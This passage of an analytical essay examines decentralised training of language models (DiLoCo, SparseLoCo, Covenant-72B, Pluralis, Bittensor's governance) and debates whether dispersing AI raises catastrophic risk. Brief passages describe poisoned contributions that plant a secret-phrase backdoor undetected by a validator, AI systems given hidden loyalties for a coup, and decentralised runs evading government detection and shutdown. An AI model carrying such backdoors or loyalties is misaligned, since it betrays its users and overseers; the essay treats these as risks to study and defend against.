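People who rely on open-weight models depend on whoever can afford to train the next one. Decentralised training would reduce that dependence by letting many owners, each with a few chips, train a single model together over the internet. It is a test of premise 2 of the dispersal argument, that the resource can be spread at all, in a part of AI that has been especially hard to spread.

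### Why training normally needs one site

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters until it predicts text well. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure its error, called the loss. They then calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjust the parameters slightly. When many chips share a batch, they must average their gradients before starting the next step. This is quick in a data centre, where the links between machines carry hundreds of gigabits a second.

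A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the sum for training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over such connections goes like this:

- The gradient has one 32-bit number for each parameter, or about 21 trillion bits. Each node, meaning one participant's machine or group of machines, has to send that much and receive as much back, which takes about 8 days.
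- Training takes about 235,000 steps.
- The whole run would therefore take about 5,000 years.

Unreliable machines are a further problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). One failure can halt every other chip, since none can continue without the average of all their results. Meta could replace the broken chip and restart from a saved copy, but owners on the internet can switch off their machines whenever they like.

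### Sending less, and less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each node keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps, *H*. It then sends only the difference between its starting and ending parameters. With *H* at 500, the nodes exchange 500 times less data, and the model is only slightly worse.

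The loss of quality grows with the number of nodes, because the copies of the model diverge while they train separately. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the computing power by a third. If that pattern continued, 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computing power as a single site to train an equally good model. This is a long extrapolation from eight nodes, but it suggests that a few large participants will do better than many small ones.

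The largest run so far used a refinement of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo, which also shrinks each message. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe each round as follows:

1. Every node starts with the same parameters, θ. Node *r* trains for *H* steps on its own share of the text and ends with θ<sub>r</sub>. Its difference is Δ<sub>r</sub> = θ − θ<sub>r</sub>.
2. The node adds the changes it left unsent in earlier rounds, *e*<sub>r</sub>, after shrinking them slightly: *m*<sub>r</sub> = β*e*<sub>r</sub> + Δ<sub>r</sub>.
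3. It picks out the largest entries of *m*<sub>r</sub>, rounds them coarsely, and sends the result, *s*<sub>r</sub>.
4. It keeps the rest for the next round, so the new *e*<sub>r</sub> is *m*<sub>r</sub> − *s*<sub>r</sub>.
5. Every node averages what all the nodes sent and moves its parameters by that amount: the new θ is θ − α × (average of *s*<sub>r</sub>).

Steps 2 and 4 make it safe to leave so much out. Suppose a model has three parameters, a node may send only one number per round, and β is 0.95. In the first round the node's differences are 10, 6 and 1, so it sends the 10 and keeps the 6 and the 1. In the second round its new differences are 2, 3 and 1. Adding 95 per cent of what it kept gives 2, 8.7 and 1.95, so it sends the 8.7, which includes most of the change to the second parameter that it held back in the first round.

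Lidin's team set *H* to 30, β to 0.95 and, for most of the run, α to 1. Nodes divided the parameters into chunks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest entries from each. Each entry took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the chunk. A chunk needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, or about 146 times less. Nodes sent these messages only once every 30 steps, so each uploaded about 4,400 times less than if it had sent full gradients at every step.

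Nodes trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging data, so they were training about 94.5 per cent of the time. In an earlier run, INTELLECT-1, nodes trained for 38 minutes and then waited more than 8 minutes, although the model was only a seventh of the size.

The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give. Each node's message was about 2 gigabytes, which takes 143 seconds to upload at their limit of 110 megabits a second. The time would roughly fit if they meant 110 megabytes a second, but few homes have a connection that is eight times faster.

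### Splitting up the model

A node that uses DiLoCo or SparseLoCo has to hold the whole model, which rules out most people's computers once the model is large. Pluralis Research, an Australian company, divides the model instead. In the system that Avraham and colleagues describe, the model's layers form seven stages, and each participant holds one. A coordinating program sends a piece of text to a machine in the first stage, passes each result to a machine in the next stage, then goes back through the same machines to calculate the gradients.

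Stages must constantly send each other data over the internet. One text of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits at each crossing, which takes over 3 seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis cut this a hundredfold by designing the model so that the data passed between stages can vary in only about 51 directions instead of 5,120. The sender transmits 51 numbers per token, and the receiver can rebuild all 5,120 exactly. Several machines hold copies of each stage and keep them similar by averaging a twentieth of their parameters every 20 steps, while training continues.

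This approach gets easier as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that crosses between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid most of the traffic between computers. Each worker trains one block of the model towards its own target, without error signals from later blocks. On a small text model, the method's loss was 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. In simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 per cent of updates arrived in time. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a large model.

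### What the runs produced

The table compares four decentralised runs with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Training operations | MMLU (per cent) |
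|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved nodes | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved nodes | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 nodes at a time, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 nodes, about 60 at a time | 3.1 × 10²² | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One company | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

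Prime Intellect, an American company, finished INTELLECT-1 in November 2024. The model showed that the method worked, but it performed poorly for its size. Epoch AI rates it about level with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same period that took a similar amount of computing power to train. Lidin's team tested a version of Consilience, a Nous Research project, and found that it did no better than guessing on MMLU.

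Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI published in March 2026, was the first of these models to match a well-known one from a data centre, LLaMA-2-70B. It used a little over half as much computing power, but this isn't evidence that training over the internet is more efficient, because developers had learned a lot about choosing training data since 2023. Covenant-72B also did worse on some tests of everyday reasoning, scoring 80.6 against 84.3 on one and 75.9 against 80.4 on another. The comparison is good evidence that compressing the messages did not greatly harm the model, but LLaMA-2-70B was weak by the standards of 2026. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, calls Covenant-72B a model you would have been "pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024".

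The Pluralis run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. It sustained about 170,000 tokens a second, 63 per cent of the rate that data-centre chips with the same theoretical power would have reached. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once, the loss rose briefly and then recovered. The final loss is harder to judge, because Avraham and colleagues compared the run with a central one that used the same compression and stopped less than halfway through. The small gap they found shows the effect of unreliable machines but doesn't include any harm from the compression.

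Pluralis admitted mainly consumer graphics cards, each with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. But half the nodes had more than about 500 gigabytes of system memory, and the median download speed was 703 megabits a second, so many of the nodes were probably rented servers rather than home computers.

Reinforcement learning, another kind of training, suits scattered machines better. Once a model can predict text, developers often have it attempt problems and then reinforce the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing power, and a machine can do it alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to train INTELLECT-2, an improved version of QwQ-32B, which is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The nodes that produced attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the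 model. Prime Intellect reported only small gains over QwQ-32B in mathematics and programming, and the project depended on Alibaba's release of QwQ-32B's weights.

### Checking strangers' work

INTELLECT-1 accepted only participants that Prime Intellect had approved. Covenant-72B was permissionless, so Covenant AI needed a way to deal with people who might send rubbish, copy someone else's work, or try to damage the model. Its answer was a program called a validator, which scores the contributions in each round:

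1. The validator assigns each participant some text to train on.
2. It quickly checks that every participant is online and has an up-to-date copy of the model.
3. For some of the participants, it measures the model's loss on a little text before and after adding their contribution. A useful contribution lowers the loss.
4. It repeats the measurement on text that it had not assigned to that participant. If the contribution helps more there than on the assigned text, the participant gets a negative score.
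5. It combines these results with a long-running rating, similar to a chess player's, because a single round involves a lot of luck.
6. It accepts at most 20 of the best contributions and scales them by their typical size, so that nobody can dominate the average by sending enormous numbers.

The fourth step detects copying. An honest participant's contribution should lower the loss more on the text the validator assigned to that participant than on other text (for example, by 0.010 rather than 0.006), because a model improves most on text it has just been trained on. A contribution copied from another participant would usually show no such advantage. Participants earn tokens according to their scores, so those who cheat lose money.

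On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of the contributions. Whenever a participant left, one of the spare participants could replace them.

The scoring tests whether a contribution improves the model's predictions of ordinary text, so it should catch laziness and crude sabotage. It would probably miss a contribution that improves those predictions but also trains the model to misbehave when a secret phrase appears in its input, because the validator has no reason to try that phrase.

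The scoring also does not show how many people took part. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different identities over the run. They treat this as a minimum because an identity can pass from one owner to another, but one owner could also have held several. As in Bitcoin, creating false identities does not by itself give anyone more influence, but someone with 20 suitable machines could fill every place in a round.

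### Could scattered computers catch up?

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that slow connections wouldn't limit decentralised training for some time, because developers had many untried ways of combining the methods above. It was less confident that they could gather enough computers. The largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest models, such as Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI. By the estimate in the previous section, OpenAI's machines at the end of 2025 could have done all the calculations for Covenant-72B in about twelve minutes.

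Decentralised runs were growing much faster, however. The largest had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs of any kind grew about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. A thousandfold gap would close in about five years, since 4⁵ is 1,024, though Epoch AI's estimate is five and a half years.

To judge whether such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two other networks that had persuaded many owners to contribute machines:

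- Folding@home, whose volunteers lend computers to simulate proteins, once reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Over 100 days that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.
- Bitcoin's miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity and could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

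From these cases, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of between 50 and 5,000. It said this would allow the current growth to continue for three to six years, but that seems too long. At the current rate of 20 times a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in under three years. By then the largest runs would also be about 100 times bigger, so even in the most favourable case decentralised runs would be about 20 times smaller when they reached their limit. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably won't catch up this decade.

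Both comparisons may also be generous. Folding@home can give each computer a separate task, so its machines hardly need to communicate. Bitcoin's hardware can't train AI, so the comparison shows only how much people will spend when a network pays them well. Bitcoin miners earn a steady income from new coins, whereas a decentralised AI project has to find customers or persuade people that its token will be valuable. Plenty of suitable hardware exists, but five American companies own most of it and have their own uses for it.

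Growth has slowed since the forecast. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1 had some 15 months earlier. That is about fivefold growth a year, the same as for the largest models, so on this measure the gap wasn't closing. At the earlier growth rate, Covenant-72B would have used nearly six times as much computing power as it did. The Pluralis run used only half as much as INTELLECT-1, though Pluralis was testing a harder method and wasn't trying to set a record.

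The figure of 20 times a year may be so high largely because the projects of 2020 were tiny. One large run could still restore the trend. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a far larger model on the network that produced Covenant-72B. To stay on the trend until the end of 2026, a run would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a trillion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. At the speed of the Covenant run, this would take more than five years, so the network would need many more machines.

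Projects that get their computing power from a single donor have got further. In September 2026 the non-profit Open Athena began training an open model called Marin with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. The training text comes to 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), which makes the run about five times the size of Covenant-72B's. The foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing power. Anyone can follow the training live and read the code, but outsiders can't add machines as they could with Covenant-72B. The project would have been hard to start without the donation.

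### Who controls a shared run?

Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars, so the training was "open to anyone" who could buy or rent one. Participants exchanged their contributions through storage accounts at Cloudflare, which had cut off the Daily Stormer and could have interrupted the training by closing those accounts. This dependence was fairly mild, since many companies sell online storage and the participants could have moved.

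They depended more heavily on Bittensor, the blockchain that paid them. It rewards work on AI with a token called TAO and is divided into "subnets", each with its own project and token. Covenant AI ran three of them. On 9 April 2026, about a month after publishing the model, the company announced that it was leaving Bittensor.

Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's promise that nobody controls it was "a lie". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare alleged that Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, had stopped the flow of new tokens to Covenant's subnets, taken away the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete, and timed token sales to put pressure on it. He also said that Steeves in effect controls all three people who officially approve changes to the network. The price of TAO fell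 by 15 per cent within two hours.

Steeves replied the next day that he couldn't stop the flow of tokens and had no privileges that other holders lacked, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of Covenant's subnet tokens because the subnets weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He didn't respond to the claim that he controls the network's upgrades.

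Bittensor's own documents support part of that claim. Bittensor's *Governance* states that three keys belonging to one organisation, the Opentensor Foundation, control upgrades and other privileged operations, and that there is currently no voting on the blockchain. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated in August 2026, describes a replacement that had not yet been introduced, and warns that the new reviewing bodies will provide no extra check on the three keyholders until they have members. Bittensor's Nakamoto coefficient for changing the rules is therefore at most 3 if we count keys and 1 if we count organisations, however many computers take part. These documents do not prove that Steeves personally directs the other keyholders.

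On Bittensor, buying and selling a subnet's token affects how many new tokens the subnet receives. The rule is the same for everybody, but a founder with large holdings can use it to cut a project's income, while a small holder can't. Steeves defended the token sales by saying that he reserved the right to buy and sell. That concedes that he could cut a project's income at will, which is what matters on Pettit's definition.

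Covenant AI was able to leave Bittensor and take its methods with it. It had published the model's weights under an open licence, so nobody could withdraw the model. Bittensor's token holders were less well protected. They had no vote on the network's rules and no warning that its best-known project was about to leave. BlockEden.xyz reports that the departure cut the value of the tokens by $900 million in twelve hours.

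Pluralis controlled its run more tightly than Covenant AI did. It decided who could join, which stage each newcomer would hold, and whose credentials to renew. It turned away 404 of the 612 would-be participants, mostly because it had capped the number of outside machines at about 60. Only its own machines held the first and last stages, and it had four more in each of the other stages. If all 44 of these machines were alike, Pluralis supplied about 56 per cent of the computing power. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and say they hope to remove the need for an operator later.

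They also write that no single party ever holds the complete weights. This was true of the outside participants, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and kept saved copies of each, so it could have assembled the whole model. In the future system they have in mind, nobody would be able to extract the weights, and the contributors could earn money by charging for access. That might pay for larger runs, but users couldn't keep a copy, as they can with an open-weight model, so they would depend on the network. Whoever held all the copies of any one stage could stop the model from working.

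Prime Intellect has moved away from training over the internet. In late 2025 it trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 chips in a single cluster, and it now sells cloud computing and tools for training models. Epoch AI thinks the success of INTELLECT-3 could lead to larger decentralised runs, since its methods would also work on scattered machines. But Prime Intellect had more experience of internet training than almost anyone, and it chose a cluster once it could afford one. As in Bitcoin mining, large sites are cheaper to run for the same work. They also don't need to compress the messages between machines or guard against participants who cheat.

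Low-communication methods are useful to large companies too, because even they struggle to find enough electricity in one place. In April 2026 Google published a version of DiLoCo in which groups of machines train separately and combine their results without waiting for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. When the researchers simulated frequent hardware failures, the machines spent 88 per cent of their time on useful training, compared with 27 per cent for the usual method. The resulting models averaged 64.1 per cent on tests, while ordinary ones averaged 64.4.

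This is architectural decentralisation without political decentralisation, like Baran's network for the Air Force. The method can also combine old and new chips in the same run and use spare machines wherever they are. Volunteers hoped these abilities would give them an advantage, but Google could use far more idle chips than they could.

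## Does spreading AI make catastrophe more likely?

Google can stop a training run across its own data centres with one order. A run on thousands of computers with different owners would be much harder to stop. People who fear Google find this reassuring, but others are alarmed by what a stranger might train. The two groups disagree about premise 5 of the dispersal argument, that spreading a resource does less harm than concentrating it.

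### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He thinks it was luck that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

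His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Research continues, and people can't uninvent what it produces.
2. At least one possible invention would make mass destruction cheap and easy.
3. Among billions of people, a few would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
4. Governments can't watch people closely enough to stop all of them in advance, and have no reliable way to make every country cooperate.
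5. Once the invention exists, devastation is therefore extremely likely, unless governments gain far greater powers of surveillance and global coordination.

By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. These steps cover only one of his four types of vulnerability. Another is a weapon that gives a large advantage to whichever side strikes first. Two hostile governments would be enough to cause a catastrophe, so keeping the weapon in a few hands wouldn't help.

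Step 2 is the hardest to establish because nobody can look inside the urn. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn analogy. He argues that new technologies build on older ones, so engineers could map where a line of research leads and identify some black balls before anyone draws them.

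Ćirković also argues that the number of people in step 3 isn't fixed. Totalitarian governments radicalise some of their victims, so a surveillance state built to catch would-be destroyers might create more of them. His main example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which an astrophysicist invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel makes the effect believable but isn't evidence of how common it is.

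### Five holders or five thousand

AI could be a black ball itself, or it could help people use other dangerous technologies. Either way, the number of people who control it matters. Let *p* be the chance that one holder causes a disaster over the next decade. If there are *n* holders and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe, *p*, is 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one holder causes one is 0.5 per cent with five holders and 99.3 per cent with 5,000. It passes 50 per cent at 693 holders. This is the simplest argument for keeping powerful AI in a few hands, but it assumes that the holders are independent, that they would all do equal harm, and that nobody can defend against them.

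The holders' risks are unlikely to be independent, because they would all be using similar technology. Suppose experts think this technology is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster per holder, or nearly harmless, with a 0.0001 per cent chance. With 5,000 holders, disaster is almost certain in the first case and very unlikely in the second, so the overall chance is about 50 per cent. Averaging the two figures first and then treating the holders as independent would give 92 per cent. Dependence can also raise the risk, since attackers copy one another and developers who fear falling behind may all cut back on testing.

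Holders also differ in how much harm they can do, since a company with a million chips has options that a hospital with one server lacks. If a disaster caused by one of the five were a thousand times worse than a disaster caused by one of the 5,000, the expected harm would be the same in both cases. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) thinks the people most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI are in the armed forces, which governments usually exempt from their safety laws. But if the technology were as destructive as Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb, even the smallest holder could devastate a city.

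Leaving out defence affects the estimate most. Other people would have AI too, and could defend against attacks by using it to repair software or detect a new disease. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster if defenders stop a given proportion of attempts.

| Attempts that defenders stop | Five holders | 5,000 holders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 per cent | 99.3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 39 per cent |
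| 99 per cent | 0.005 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.0005 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

Defenders would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to make 5,000 holders as safe as five undefended ones. Google says Gmail blocks spam at about that rate, but a spam message that gets through rarely does much harm.

### Evidence on misuse

These sums use invented probabilities, but experiments can measure how much AI helps an untrained person do something difficult. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use mid-2025 AI models as well as the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

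However, the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the whole set that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn most beginners into competent biologists, but weak evidence about people who already had some training. The models are also now well over a year old.

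Developers have judged some newer models to be more dangerous. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, the one for existing chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and treating a model as dangerous is partly a precaution.

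The judgments matter for open-weight models, which reach similar abilities some months later and whose developers can't repair a safeguard after release.

An attacker needs more than advice from a model. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of each laboratory owning a machine to make it. If such controls work, a society could let AI spread widely and still monitor the scarce materials. These controls would help less against cyberattacks, which need hardly any materials.

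### Seizing power with AI

Five holders might also deliberately use their position to seize power. People who want to take over a country have always needed many others to help them. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament, but many of the soldiers held back, and enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down within hours. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make such helpers unnecessary, and they describe three ways this could happen.

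| Route | Who could take it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of state or military commander | Armed forces and government offices that run largely on AI, and systems that obey one person even when the orders are illegal |
| Secret loyalty | A senior person at an AI developer | Control over training, inspectors who miss the hidden loyalty, and customers such as armies that use the system widely |
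| Exclusive access | A developer's leaders, or officials who work with them | AI far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking, and the computing power to use it on a large scale |

Spreading AI works best against exclusive access, since a group can't surprise its opponents with abilities they also have. It also helps against secret loyalties if an army buys its systems from several independent suppliers, because a plotter inside one company would control only part of the army. It does little about systems openly loyal to one leader, because a president who already commands an automated army doesn't need a better model than the public has. The remedy for that is a check on the president, such as systems that refuse illegal orders and that no single official can reprogram.

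Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on armies and governments handing much more work to machines. But each route follows from how past coups have failed. Davidson and colleagues want developers to submit to audits and to share access to the most powerful systems with several institutions, which could include courts and legislatures. They don't conclude that everyone should have these systems. Their proposal would increase the number of holders from one or two to perhaps dozens, far fewer than 5,000.

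### Oversight that depends on concentration

Auditors have to find AI developers before they can inspect them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues gave four reasons why governments can use computing power to find and regulate developers. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips that use a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas people can copy data and programs freely. Officials can count chips and operations. Very few companies make advanced chips, so a government has to deal with only a handful of suppliers. Sastry and colleagues also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

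The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, about twenty times as many as the largest training run over the internet so far. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. The table summarises Ansari's assessment of some tools that could check those figures.

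| Tool | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Each company has records only of its own customers |
| Software that recognises AI training from a machine's activity | Usable now with cooperative customers | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Electricity monitoring | Usable now as a rough guide | It can't distinguish AI from, say, climate simulation |
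| Identity checks on customers | Needs some engineering | A customer can go to several companies or countries |
| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more years to spread | Nobody has a working prototype |

The tools an international treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari worries that they may be ready only after chip making has spread to more companies and countries, when it will be too late to build them into most of the world's chips.

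According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), decentralised training weakens this kind of oversight at two points, the first of which is detection. The largest training runs use well over 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 households. A run spread over many sites looks less unusual at each one, and if its organisers rent machines from several cloud companies, no single company has a record of the whole run. Enforcing a law that applies above a fixed number of operations then depends on those companies sharing information.

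The second question is whether governments could still shut down a dangerous model. Open weights alone don't prevent this, because running a model for many users still takes large clusters, and officials know where most of those are. They would have no large cluster to shut down if a network of small machines trained and ran a model by itself, replacing any machine that dropped out. Kryś and colleagues say no project has yet achieved this. The projects in the previous section hadn't, since Pluralis decided who could join its run and three keyholders could change Bittensor's rules.

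Governments would still have several levers:

- Low-communication methods change where the chips are but don't reduce the number needed, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful. They suggest extending them to fast memory and the equipment that links chips.
- Cloud companies could check customers' identities and share warnings about divided training runs.
- Large developers will probably stay ahead, because they can adopt any new method too, so rules for them would still cover the most capable models.
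- Officials can put pressure on the companies that connect and pay participants, as they did with Tornado Cash.

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised training is good or bad overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay far behind the leading ones and defences improve in the meantime. They also list benefits, including less concentrated power and the chance to train on private records without collecting them in one place.

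### Building defences first

Buterin's programme, d/acc, relies on those defences. The *d* stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and *acc* for acceleration. Buterin (2023) argued in *My techno-optimism* that technology has done so much good that even a ten-year delay would be very harmful. He also argued that chasing profit won't produce the safest inventions first, so people have to choose which ones to speed up.

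In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin uses geography to make a political argument for better defences. He contrasts Switzerland, where mountains have helped a free society survive among stronger neighbours, with the Mongolian steppes, where people had to conquer or be conquered. If attack is easy, he argues, people live in constant danger until someone offers to protect them and stays in charge. Better defences would make the whole world more like Switzerland, so nobody would need such a protector.

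Disease is his best example. He asks Wiblin to imagine an artificial plague in which each infected person infects 18 others. To stop it, people have to cut transmission by more than 94 per cent. That sounds hopeless for any single measure, but several can be combined. If air filters block 70 per cent of transmission, masks block 60 per cent of the rest, and staying at home after a positive test blocks 60 per cent of what remains, each case leads to

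18 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.86

new cases, and the outbreak dies out. If the filters blocked only 60 per cent, the result would be 1.15 and it would keep growing. None of these measures requires an authority to know who released the disease. Buterin thinks many of them would take at most $5 billion of government money, about a six-hundredth of what the five largest American technology companies have committed to future spending.

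The case is weaker when attackers and defenders can use the same tool. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and the defender has to repair every flaw while an attacker needs only one. Defences also take years to install. Buterin considers this delay the most convincing objection to his first essay, because superintelligent AI might arrive before most buildings have air filters.

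His 2025 essay therefore adds two ways to slow the danger. The first is legal liability, mainly for users of AI but also for developers and for owners of poorly protected equipment that an AI system takes over. The second is the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, which he would support only if liability seemed too weak. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off only one company's chips or exempt an army's.

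The rule against singling anyone out addresses Pettit's worry about power that its holder can use against particular people at will. But the chips keep running only if all three bodies agree, so any one could threaten to shut down the whole industry to get something it wanted. The scheme also depends on a few companies making the world's chips. Buterin himself warned in 2024 that once there was a way to impose a pause, people would try to seize it for other purposes. He calls both measures stopgaps because he expects that in five years a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

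By November 2026 he had become more cautious and backed slowing the race to build AI data centres, according to *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026).

### Acceleration without central control

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the chip company Extropic, opposes steering of this kind. He helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the name Beff Jezos. Its supporters want AI to advance as fast as possible. He debated Buterin on a podcast that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) reposted in April 2026. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) describes the dispute as one over whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress, and who would benefit.

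According to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Verdon doesn't want a monopoly either, but he thinks decentralised safeguards may fail to prevent one, and that developers who slow down to build them could let less scrupulous competitors pull ahead. Blockchains do little about the concentration of chip making, for example. This criticism is fair, since Covenant-72B's "open" training run needed expensive Nvidia servers. Extropic is trying to make AI chips that use far less energy, and if it succeeds, more people could afford to run powerful models.

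Verdon's position is strongest against the assumption that a pause would apply equally to everybody. Any authority able to enforce one would be very powerful, and developers outside its reach would carry on. Its weakness is that it relies on competition to spread power afterwards. Bitcoin mining and Ethereum's block building are open to competitors, yet a few organisations dominate them. Cheap, efficient chips would also make AI training harder for governments to detect, so e/acc needs good defences as much as d/acc does but has no plan for building them first.

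### A network that nobody can copy

Ben Goertzel, the founder of the decentralised AI project SingularityNET, wants to build a global AI system that runs on many people's machines and belongs to no one. He argues that this would be safer than any realistic attempt by a company or government to keep AI locked up. But he admits in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* that someone could copy part of the network, train away its good aims and use it for harm.

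His solution is to keep no part worth stealing in one place. In his design, the most valuable component chooses the next step of reasoning from the many possible ones. The network would learn this skill from experience in many fields, then divide it among many machines by a method called secret sharing.

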